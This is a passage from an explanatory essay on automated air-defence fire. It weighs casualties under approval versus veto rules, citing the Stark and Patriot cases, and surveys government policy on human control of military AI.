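The two missiles that hit the Stark killed 37 people, or about 18 each, and a fighter carries a crew of at most two. If every missile that the ship doesn't engage hits it and every jet fired on is lost with a crew of two, about 65 people die on average under the approval rule in the first case and about one under the veto rule. In the second case, about nine die under the approval rule and about seven under the veto rule. On these figures, the case for automatic fire is very strong against a real raid and weak when most of the tracks are friendly. But if the one friendly aircraft in the first case were an airliner with 290 people aboard, about 145 people would die on average under the veto rule, more than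 twice as many as under the approval rule.

Hawley accepts that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. Operators who supervised the system too closely could be overwhelmed or hold it back when it needed to act. He objects to using the same automated mode among friendly aircraft with crews who do not question it. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to scrutinize it more closely.

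Requiring approval to fire is a disadvantage only when time runs out. Patriot crews in 2003 do not seem to have faced many missiles at once, so requiring approval would probably have let few through, at least where a crew had close to a minute. A sensible default is therefore to require approval while the crew can keep up, and to switch to automatic fire against missiles when it can't. Someone still has to recognise when to switch, and switching too early puts friendly aircraft at risk for as long as the automatic mode stays on.

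### What governments ask for

Official policy supports several of these remedies but mostly does not address the question of time. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are directly relevant to the confusion over Patriot's launchers.

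The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is US-led and not legally binding.

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United States and its allies have proposed measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

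In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Under the agreement as Bessent described it, an officer with ten seconds to veto eight shots would count as involved.
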